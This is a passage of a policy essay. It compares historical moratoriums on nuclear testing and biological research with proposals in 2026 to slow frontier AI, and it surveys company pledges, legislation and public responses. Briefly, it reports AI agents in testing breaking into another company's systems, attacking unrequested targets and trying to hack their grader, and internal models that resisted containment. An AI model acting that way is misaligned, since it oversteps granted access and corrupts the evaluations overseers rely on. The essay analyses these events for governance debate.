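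In 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test until someone else did, as Time reported. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960, but the United States and Britain did not test. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a large series of tests. That October it set off a 50-megaton bomb, the most powerful in history, according to ADST (2016), an American association that records diplomats' memories. Soviet engineers had almost certainly been preparing during the moratorium. The United States responded with underground tests within weeks of the first Soviet test, but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring.

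The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, nearly all of them in the 16 months after the moratorium ended. That was about four times the monthly rate before the moratorium. The earlier figure omits underground tests, but these were still rare then. The Berlin crisis might have sped up testing anyway, but the surge resembles what Kokotajlo fears if an AI agreement breaks down.

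In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a narrower ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which countries could detect without inspecting each other's territory. The American military chiefs accepted it on conditions that included continued underground testing. The treaty protected people from fallout but hardly slowed the arms race, because underground tests became routine.

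### Nuclear testing since the 1990s

The five original nuclear powers stopped testing altogether at the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, and the United States in 1992. France and China each finished a final series of tests in 1996. That year the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion. India and Pakistan tested in 1998. North Korea, the only country to test this century, did so six times between 2006 and 2017.

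The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never legally taken effect. It has 188 signatures, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counts 179 ratifications, but certain named countries must all ratify it first. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The main nuclear powers have nevertheless followed the ban for thirty years, though they could stop without withdrawing from a treaty in force.

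On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions (Madhani 2025, *Trump’s nuclear weapons tests will involve ‘noncritical explosions,’ not atomic blasts*). A White House official still said nothing had been ruled out, according to an article on a University of Arizona website. Russia warned that it would test if the United States did.

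In February 2026 the US government accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. China called the charge groundless. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty's monitoring network picked up two tiny tremors twelve seconds apart. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, a tenth of the size the Geneva scientists hoped to detect in 1958. These two events were far smaller, and the network's head said the data were not enough to determine their cause. Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

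A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In rock, this makes the explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-ton test would resemble one of about 8 to 15 tons. The treaty allows inspections to settle such cases, but only once it takes effect. On 30 September, the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, set off conventional explosives under the Nevada desert to get better at detecting muffled tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was seeking mutual visits to nuclear sites with China.

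The moratorium on nuclear testing has survived so far. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that no country was openly violating the test ban treaty in October 2026. But the moratorium is less secure than its age suggests, because the United States, Russia and China all maintain programmes that would let them resume full tests (Arms Control Association, 2026).

The moratorium on nuclear testing has lasted partly because the leading powers had little more to gain from testing. The United States carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests, and its scientists can now check warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected new American tests to help other countries catch up. Most of the cost of compliance has been spending on these substitutes for testing.

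China had less reason to be satisfied, but it stopped testing after only 45 tests, far fewer than the United States. A country that is behind will therefore sometimes accept a freeze, although *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. But China already had weapons that could deter an attack, and it might not feel equally secure if a pause left it behind in AI.

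### The funding pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers then voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year. In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu earlier that year, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked scientists who already had funding to stop.

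The US funding pause on gain-of-function virus research lasted three years and two months. It initially halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 after the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals, although no one had proven the experiments safe. The scientists whose work stopped were affected most, while others could continue with private or foreign money. COVID-19 revived the dispute, and in May 2025 Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments.

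A government can easily enforce a pause on work that it pays for. Stopping AI companies would be harder, because they can raise their own money. Exemptions could also weaken an AI pause, since they allowed nearly half of the projects halted by the funding pause to resume while it was officially still in force.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought such weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be much use to a country that had nuclear ones, and worried that weaker countries might copy them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The convention, which nearly every country has joined, bans developing, making or storing these weapons but allows research on vaccines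 and other peaceful uses.

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. In the early 1970s the government set up an organisation called Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but helped to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

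The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Despite American suspicions about Sverdlovsk, Western governments did not learn how large the Soviet programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. For 17 years, the countries that had given up their biological weapons were exposed to a rival that was still improving its own.

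Most countries gave up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly kept developing them until it collapsed, which weakens the common claim that the world has successfully given them up. The Soviet programme did not provide a decisive advantage, partly because the United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation. A secret superintelligence project might need far fewer people than Biopreparat, the agency that ran much of the Soviet programme, and its rivals might have no comparable deterrent.

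### How the Iran deal and the START treaties ended

Iran's nuclear agreement had much stronger inspections. In 2015 Iran promised the United States, China, Russia and three European countries that it would enrich uranium only to a low level for 15 years and give up about 98% of its stockpile. In return, those countries agreed to lift sanctions. The limits took effect in January 2016, and international inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying.

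Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, after 28 months. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The United States restored its sanctions, so Iran lost much of the reward for complying. In 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

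Inspectors reported that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal, but a new American president who opposed the deal withdrew from it. If an election ended an AI pause in the same way, the country that had sacrificed more would have reason to distrust the next offer.

The first START treaty, in force from 1994 to 2009, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 after a gap of 14 months. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, down from about 10,000 in 1990, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Both countries gave up weapons they could spare, which saved maintenance costs, and each kept enough to destroy the other.

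New START weakened before it expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Relations collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a year later Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would respect the main limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two presidents used in 2021. It expired in February 2026, the same week the United States accused China of secret nuclear testing, according to Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. The Trump administration wanted any new agreement to include China.

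START supports Alexander's point that rivals can keep an agreement going for decades. But it also shows how an agreement can lose first its inspections and then the political support needed to replace it.

### Low demand, verification and stigma

| Restraint | How long it lasted | Verification | Commercial value of what stopped | Military value of what stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium | 7 months | Informal, among scientists | Small at first, later very large | Little known |
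| First nuclear test moratorium | 34 months | Remote sensors, no inspections | Almost none | High |
| Nuclear testing halt since the 1990s | 30 years for all five original powers, and continuing | Strong for larger explosions | Almost none | Low for countries with many past tests |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | 38 months | Control of grants | Small | Small |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 51 years, and continuing, with a major violation for 17 | None | Almost none | Low in American eyes, high in Soviet eyes |
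| Iran nuclear deal | 28 months until the United States left | Very strong | Modest | High |
| START treaties | 30 years in force, with a gap | Strong until 2020 | Almost none | Moderate, since large arsenals remained |

The restraints that lasted longest mostly stopped things their members did not badly want. Verification is less closely correlated with how long a restraint lasts. The Iran deal had some of the strictest inspections ever negotiated and failed within three years, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none and remains in force. But a treaty can remain in force while a member secretly breaks it, and without verification the other members may not know whether anyone is still complying.

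The two halts to nuclear testing allow a closer comparison, because the same countries stopped the same activity. The first lasted less than three years, and the second has lasted thirty. By the 1990s the Cold War was over, the leading powers had learned most of what they wanted from test explosions, and sensors were much better. These changes happened at about the same time, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to lower demand for testing and how much to better verification.

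Stigma also seems to have helped. Even the Soviet government never claimed a right to biological weapons, and hid its programme instead. Nuclear explosions were routine in the 1950s, but today a single one would cause an international crisis. Stigma works better against governments that care about their reputations than against secret programmes or determined individuals. After the DNA-editing tool CRISPR appeared, scientists called for restraint in changing the genes of human embryos. *Trust in Science* compares the process behind this call to the one that led to Asilomar. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of gene-edited twins. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

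Companies now openly compete to build superintelligence, so any stigma against it would have to develop. A stigma did develop against nuclear testing, but only after fallout had made the harm clear. A National Cancer Institute study that Burr and Montford cite tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

Seven well-known cases are too few to settle which cause matters most. Low demand also makes stigma easier to establish, because people rarely condemn a technology they depend on.

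The long halt to nuclear testing is evidence that a long pause on advanced AI is possible. It has lasted through five changes of American president, the wars in Iraq and Ukraine, and the failure of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to take effect, and it required neither wartime resolve nor a world government. The nuclear powers kept their existing weapons and gave up only the explosions they would use to develop new ones, much as AI users would keep existing systems during a pause.

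These precedents give less reason for optimism because none of the countries gave up anything as valuable as advanced AI might be. A new warhead design would have added little to the security of a country that could already destroy its enemies, whereas the next AI model could bring in enormous revenue and might give its owner a military lead. Recombinant DNA was the only technology on the list with comparable commercial promise. Scientists stopped the experiments for seven months, at a time when most of them didn't yet realize how much money the technique could make.

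People usually complied with moratoriums for longer when they had a substitute for what was banned. Weapons designers moved their tests underground after 1963 and turned to computer simulations after 1992, while vaccine research continued under the Biological Weapons Convention. In an AI pause, existing models and specialised tools might satisfy people for a few years, but probably not once they believed that only a more capable system could cure a disease or protect their country.

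## How companies, governments and the public responded to the warnings of 2026

Most of the people who followed earlier moratoriums stood to lose little money by stopping their work. In September 2026, by contrast, the heads of the companies with the most to gain from better AI said publicly that it was advancing too fast, and a researcher who had just left one of those companies warned that it could cause human extinction. The response since then is early evidence of how much people will give up when experts tell them that survival is at stake.

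### From June to September

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in a blog post on 4 June. It warned that AI might soon design and build its own successors with little human help, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's systems. The company wanted the world to have the option to slow or briefly pause development, provided that all the leading developers joined in and could prove they had done so.

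The post gave few details about how this would work. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called a slowdown "literally impossible" and said that Elon Musk would never slow down. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic, then worth $965 billion, had filed confidentially to go public only days before the post. Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

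In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. OpenAI learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it weeks later, according to *一边狂奔一边喊停！AI大佬罕见达成共识* (2026), a retelling of a *New York Times* story by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The following month OpenAI said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

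On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His warning reached many more people than earlier ones had, and members of Congress begged Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a law to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI.

Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was doing more of the work of building new AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

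Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that companies would not have to halt training or technical progress, so he was asking for a slowdown rather than a pause. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

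The other company heads answered the same day. Musk, who now runs an AI business inside SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed soon afterwards, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct that evening. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four companies rarely agree. Musk's statement contradicted, at least in words, what Giansiracusa had predicted about him three months earlier.

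World leaders took up the subject at the United Nations later that month. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman and Amodei then briefed the Security Council, where they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted governments to halt recursive self-improvement and license AI companies. The campaigner Andrea Miotti went further that week in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), urging governments not to wait for another warning shot.

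The campaign also spread beyond politicians and researchers. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is a petition for a global slowdown through international agreements. It is led by video creators who together have more than 300 million subscribers, and its plan includes tracking AI chips and creating an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The creators signed for different reasons. One was alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, another wanted to protect the environment, and a third wanted to fight misinformation. A broad coalition like this can win a vote, but its members may disagree about when a slowdown should end, and some could be satisfied by laws that do nothing about superintelligence.

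### Trump, the White House accord and China

President Trump dismissed the warnings. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, and at the United Nations he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House announced the accord together with support for more data centres, according to *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026).

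Trump's tone softened after that. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He had moved from denying the danger to saying that it needed careful management, but he was still far from treating it as a threat to survival.

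Fear of China also limits what supporters of a slowdown will accept. Amodei warned in September that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By that estimate, democracies could hardly gain the year or two he hopes for unless China slowed down too.

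China has given little sign of wanting to slow AI development. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody there was having the same second thoughts. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse, AsiaOne reported, but these would not slow development inside the country. The two governments have begun to cooperate on accidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praised the White House for steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency and build some trust, but it would not require either country to give up any capability. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

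### What the companies gave up

David Sacks, a former Trump official, had dared OpenAI and Anthropic on 12 September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt. Dave Karpf made a related criticism from the other side of politics in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down, and he doubted that the industry should regulate itself.

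Statements that require no sacrifice cannot settle this argument, because a company could make them whether it was sincere or wanted publicity. Actions that do require sacrifice are better evidence, and several companies have taken some since September. Amodei announced most of these on 30 November in his second essay.

| Action | What the company gives up | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays the main training of its next model from November to at least January | At least six weeks | Sell and use its existing models |
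| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones | Two weeks of that model's help with capability research | Use the model for safety work, and older models for any research |
| Anthropic pauses the general release of new leading models until its safeguards against misuse improve | Sales of those models | Use them inside the company |
| Anthropic moves more than 100 staff to safety and security | Some of its senior capability researchers | Continue capability research with the rest |
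| OpenAI puts off going public until after 2026 | A large sale of shares this year | Raise money privately |

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, although no accident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as ready to wait longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Tying the delay to results as well as a date is a small version of the exit condition that a pause would need. But Anthropic alone decides whether it has met the condition, and it describes these steps as experiments.

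Investors did not treat the announcement as a loss. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier at $83 a share, and its shares rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning the essay appeared, according to Parekh. One morning's trading proves little, and investors may have thought that the delay would avert an accident or a harsher law. Still, shareholders gained that morning, an advantage wartime governments could not count on when they asked people for sacrifices.

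Olle Häggström, the critic of Bostrom's calculations, was scathing about the 14-day wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that Anthropic could still stop its AI for another six generations of models, in which case six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 extra days. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, but will not adopt it while competitors are free to ignore it.

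Suppose a company builds a new leading model every three months and cannot improve the next one while it waits. A 14-day wait would slow it by about 13%, and a 90-day wait by about half. Both effects would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep working with older models.

Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop even if its rivals don't. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and Scott Alexander argued against it in November. Under the two-state model described earlier, stopping alone is the right choice only for someone who thinks catastrophe is far worse than defeat. Amodei could therefore refuse to wait 90 days alone and still be truly afraid, but his refusal also shows how little even a frightened competitor may do without an agreement. For the same reason, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have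 asked the government to make a slowdown possible, according to Team Human.

Other commitments give the companies reasons not to pause. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, in the filing for its share sale, according to Fortune's report on the company's third-quarter results. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so at that rate the spending equals about 13 years of revenue. The payments fall over many years, and the company could use the hardware to run existing models for more customers. But it expects to grow enormously, which a long pause would make much harder, and each new contract of this kind raises the cost of stopping.

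### Whether progress slowed

So far it has not. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November, METR found that this length, measured mostly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. At this pace, Anthropic's six-week delay equals a little more than a third of a doubling.

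Companies also kept releasing new models. Google had released Gemini 4 by late October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, three months after promising to slow Astra's development. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. All three companies were among those whose leaders had endorsed a slowdown in September.

These facts are weaker evidence of insincerity than they seem. Companies had probably done much of the work on the autumn's models before September, and METR's trend covers many months before the warnings. A slowdown that began in September might not show up in public models until well into 2027. The figures do show that the promises had not yet produced a visible change or gained much extra time.

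Public releases may also become a poor guide to what AI companies' most advanced models can do. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

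Withholding a model protects the public from misuse and costs the company sales, but it does not pause development. A company can still use the secret model to design its successor, so capabilities could grow quickly while customers saw nothing new. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The 14-day wait, though short, is more relevant to superintelligence than the halt on releases because it directly addresses internal use.

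### Bills in Congress and the Manchester Compact

By 4 December members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how much further they would go.

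Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, although they could presumably still build one without it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to a slowdown. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make the companies liable when their models harm outsiders without being told to, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

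Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's trend continued for that long, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double five times, from 27 hours to about five months of full-time work. Trends of this kind can break, but if this one held, the law would regulate very different systems from those it was written for.

The proposals also have little time left, because any bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The new Congress may be friendlier, since Lotz reports that power in Washington is about to shift and that demands for restrictions are growing. Amodei's outline for a law includes mandatory testing and the power to block both releases and internal training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's positions on state laws and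 liability, though he considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate". Trump could still veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which gives the proposal an advantage over the declaration by 22 countries in September. But nothing announced for the compact would limit training or computing power, and Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait for the international principles.

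### Two readings of the year

Someone hopeful about a pause can point to how recent these responses are. In June a mathematician said there was no chance of a slowdown. By the end of November four company heads had endorsed one, outside evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic, and Congress had three proposals that would let the government block a model. Earlier restraints took longer. Federal rules on recombinant DNA came two years after biologists asked for a moratorium, and the nuclear powers took five years to get from their first moratorium to a treaty. Most Americans had told pollsters for months that AI was moving too fast, so politicians who acted would not be far ahead of public opinion.

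A sceptic could reply that nuclear testing at least stopped while the diplomats talked. In 2026 the people who said they were most afraid gave up six weeks, some sales and the work of about a hundred researchers, while the technology kept improving at a record pace. If AI really doubles its abilities every few months, the slowness of law is no excuse, because that slowness may make a timely response impossible.

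The sceptic is right about the sacrifices made so far, but they do not show what a government would do if it were convinced that survival was at stake. Trump never accepted that it was, so American policy in 2026 tells us more about whether warnings can persuade a government than about how a persuaded government would act. The companies provide better evidence of how those who are persuaded act, and they have behaved much as if they would sacrifice more only if everyone else did.

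The next evidence will come in January. If Anthropic fell short of its safety goals and kept waiting while OpenAI or Google moved ahead, investors could no longer mistake its sacrifice for good publicity. The delay would count for even more if its rivals matched it or adopted a 60-day wait. If Anthropic began training on schedule without saying what had improved, or dropped the 14-day wait when a competitor overtook it, the sceptics' reading would become more plausible.

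Governments could also supply stronger evidence. A law that limited the pace of development, took effect within months and applied to internal models would show that alarm could overcome the industry's money. So would talks between the United States and China that went beyond a hotline to inspections of each other's data centres. If Congress instead passed only disclosure rules, the Manchester Compact had no way to check compliance, and METR's doubling time was still under four months in late 2027, it would be hard to keep attributing the weak response to a lack of time.
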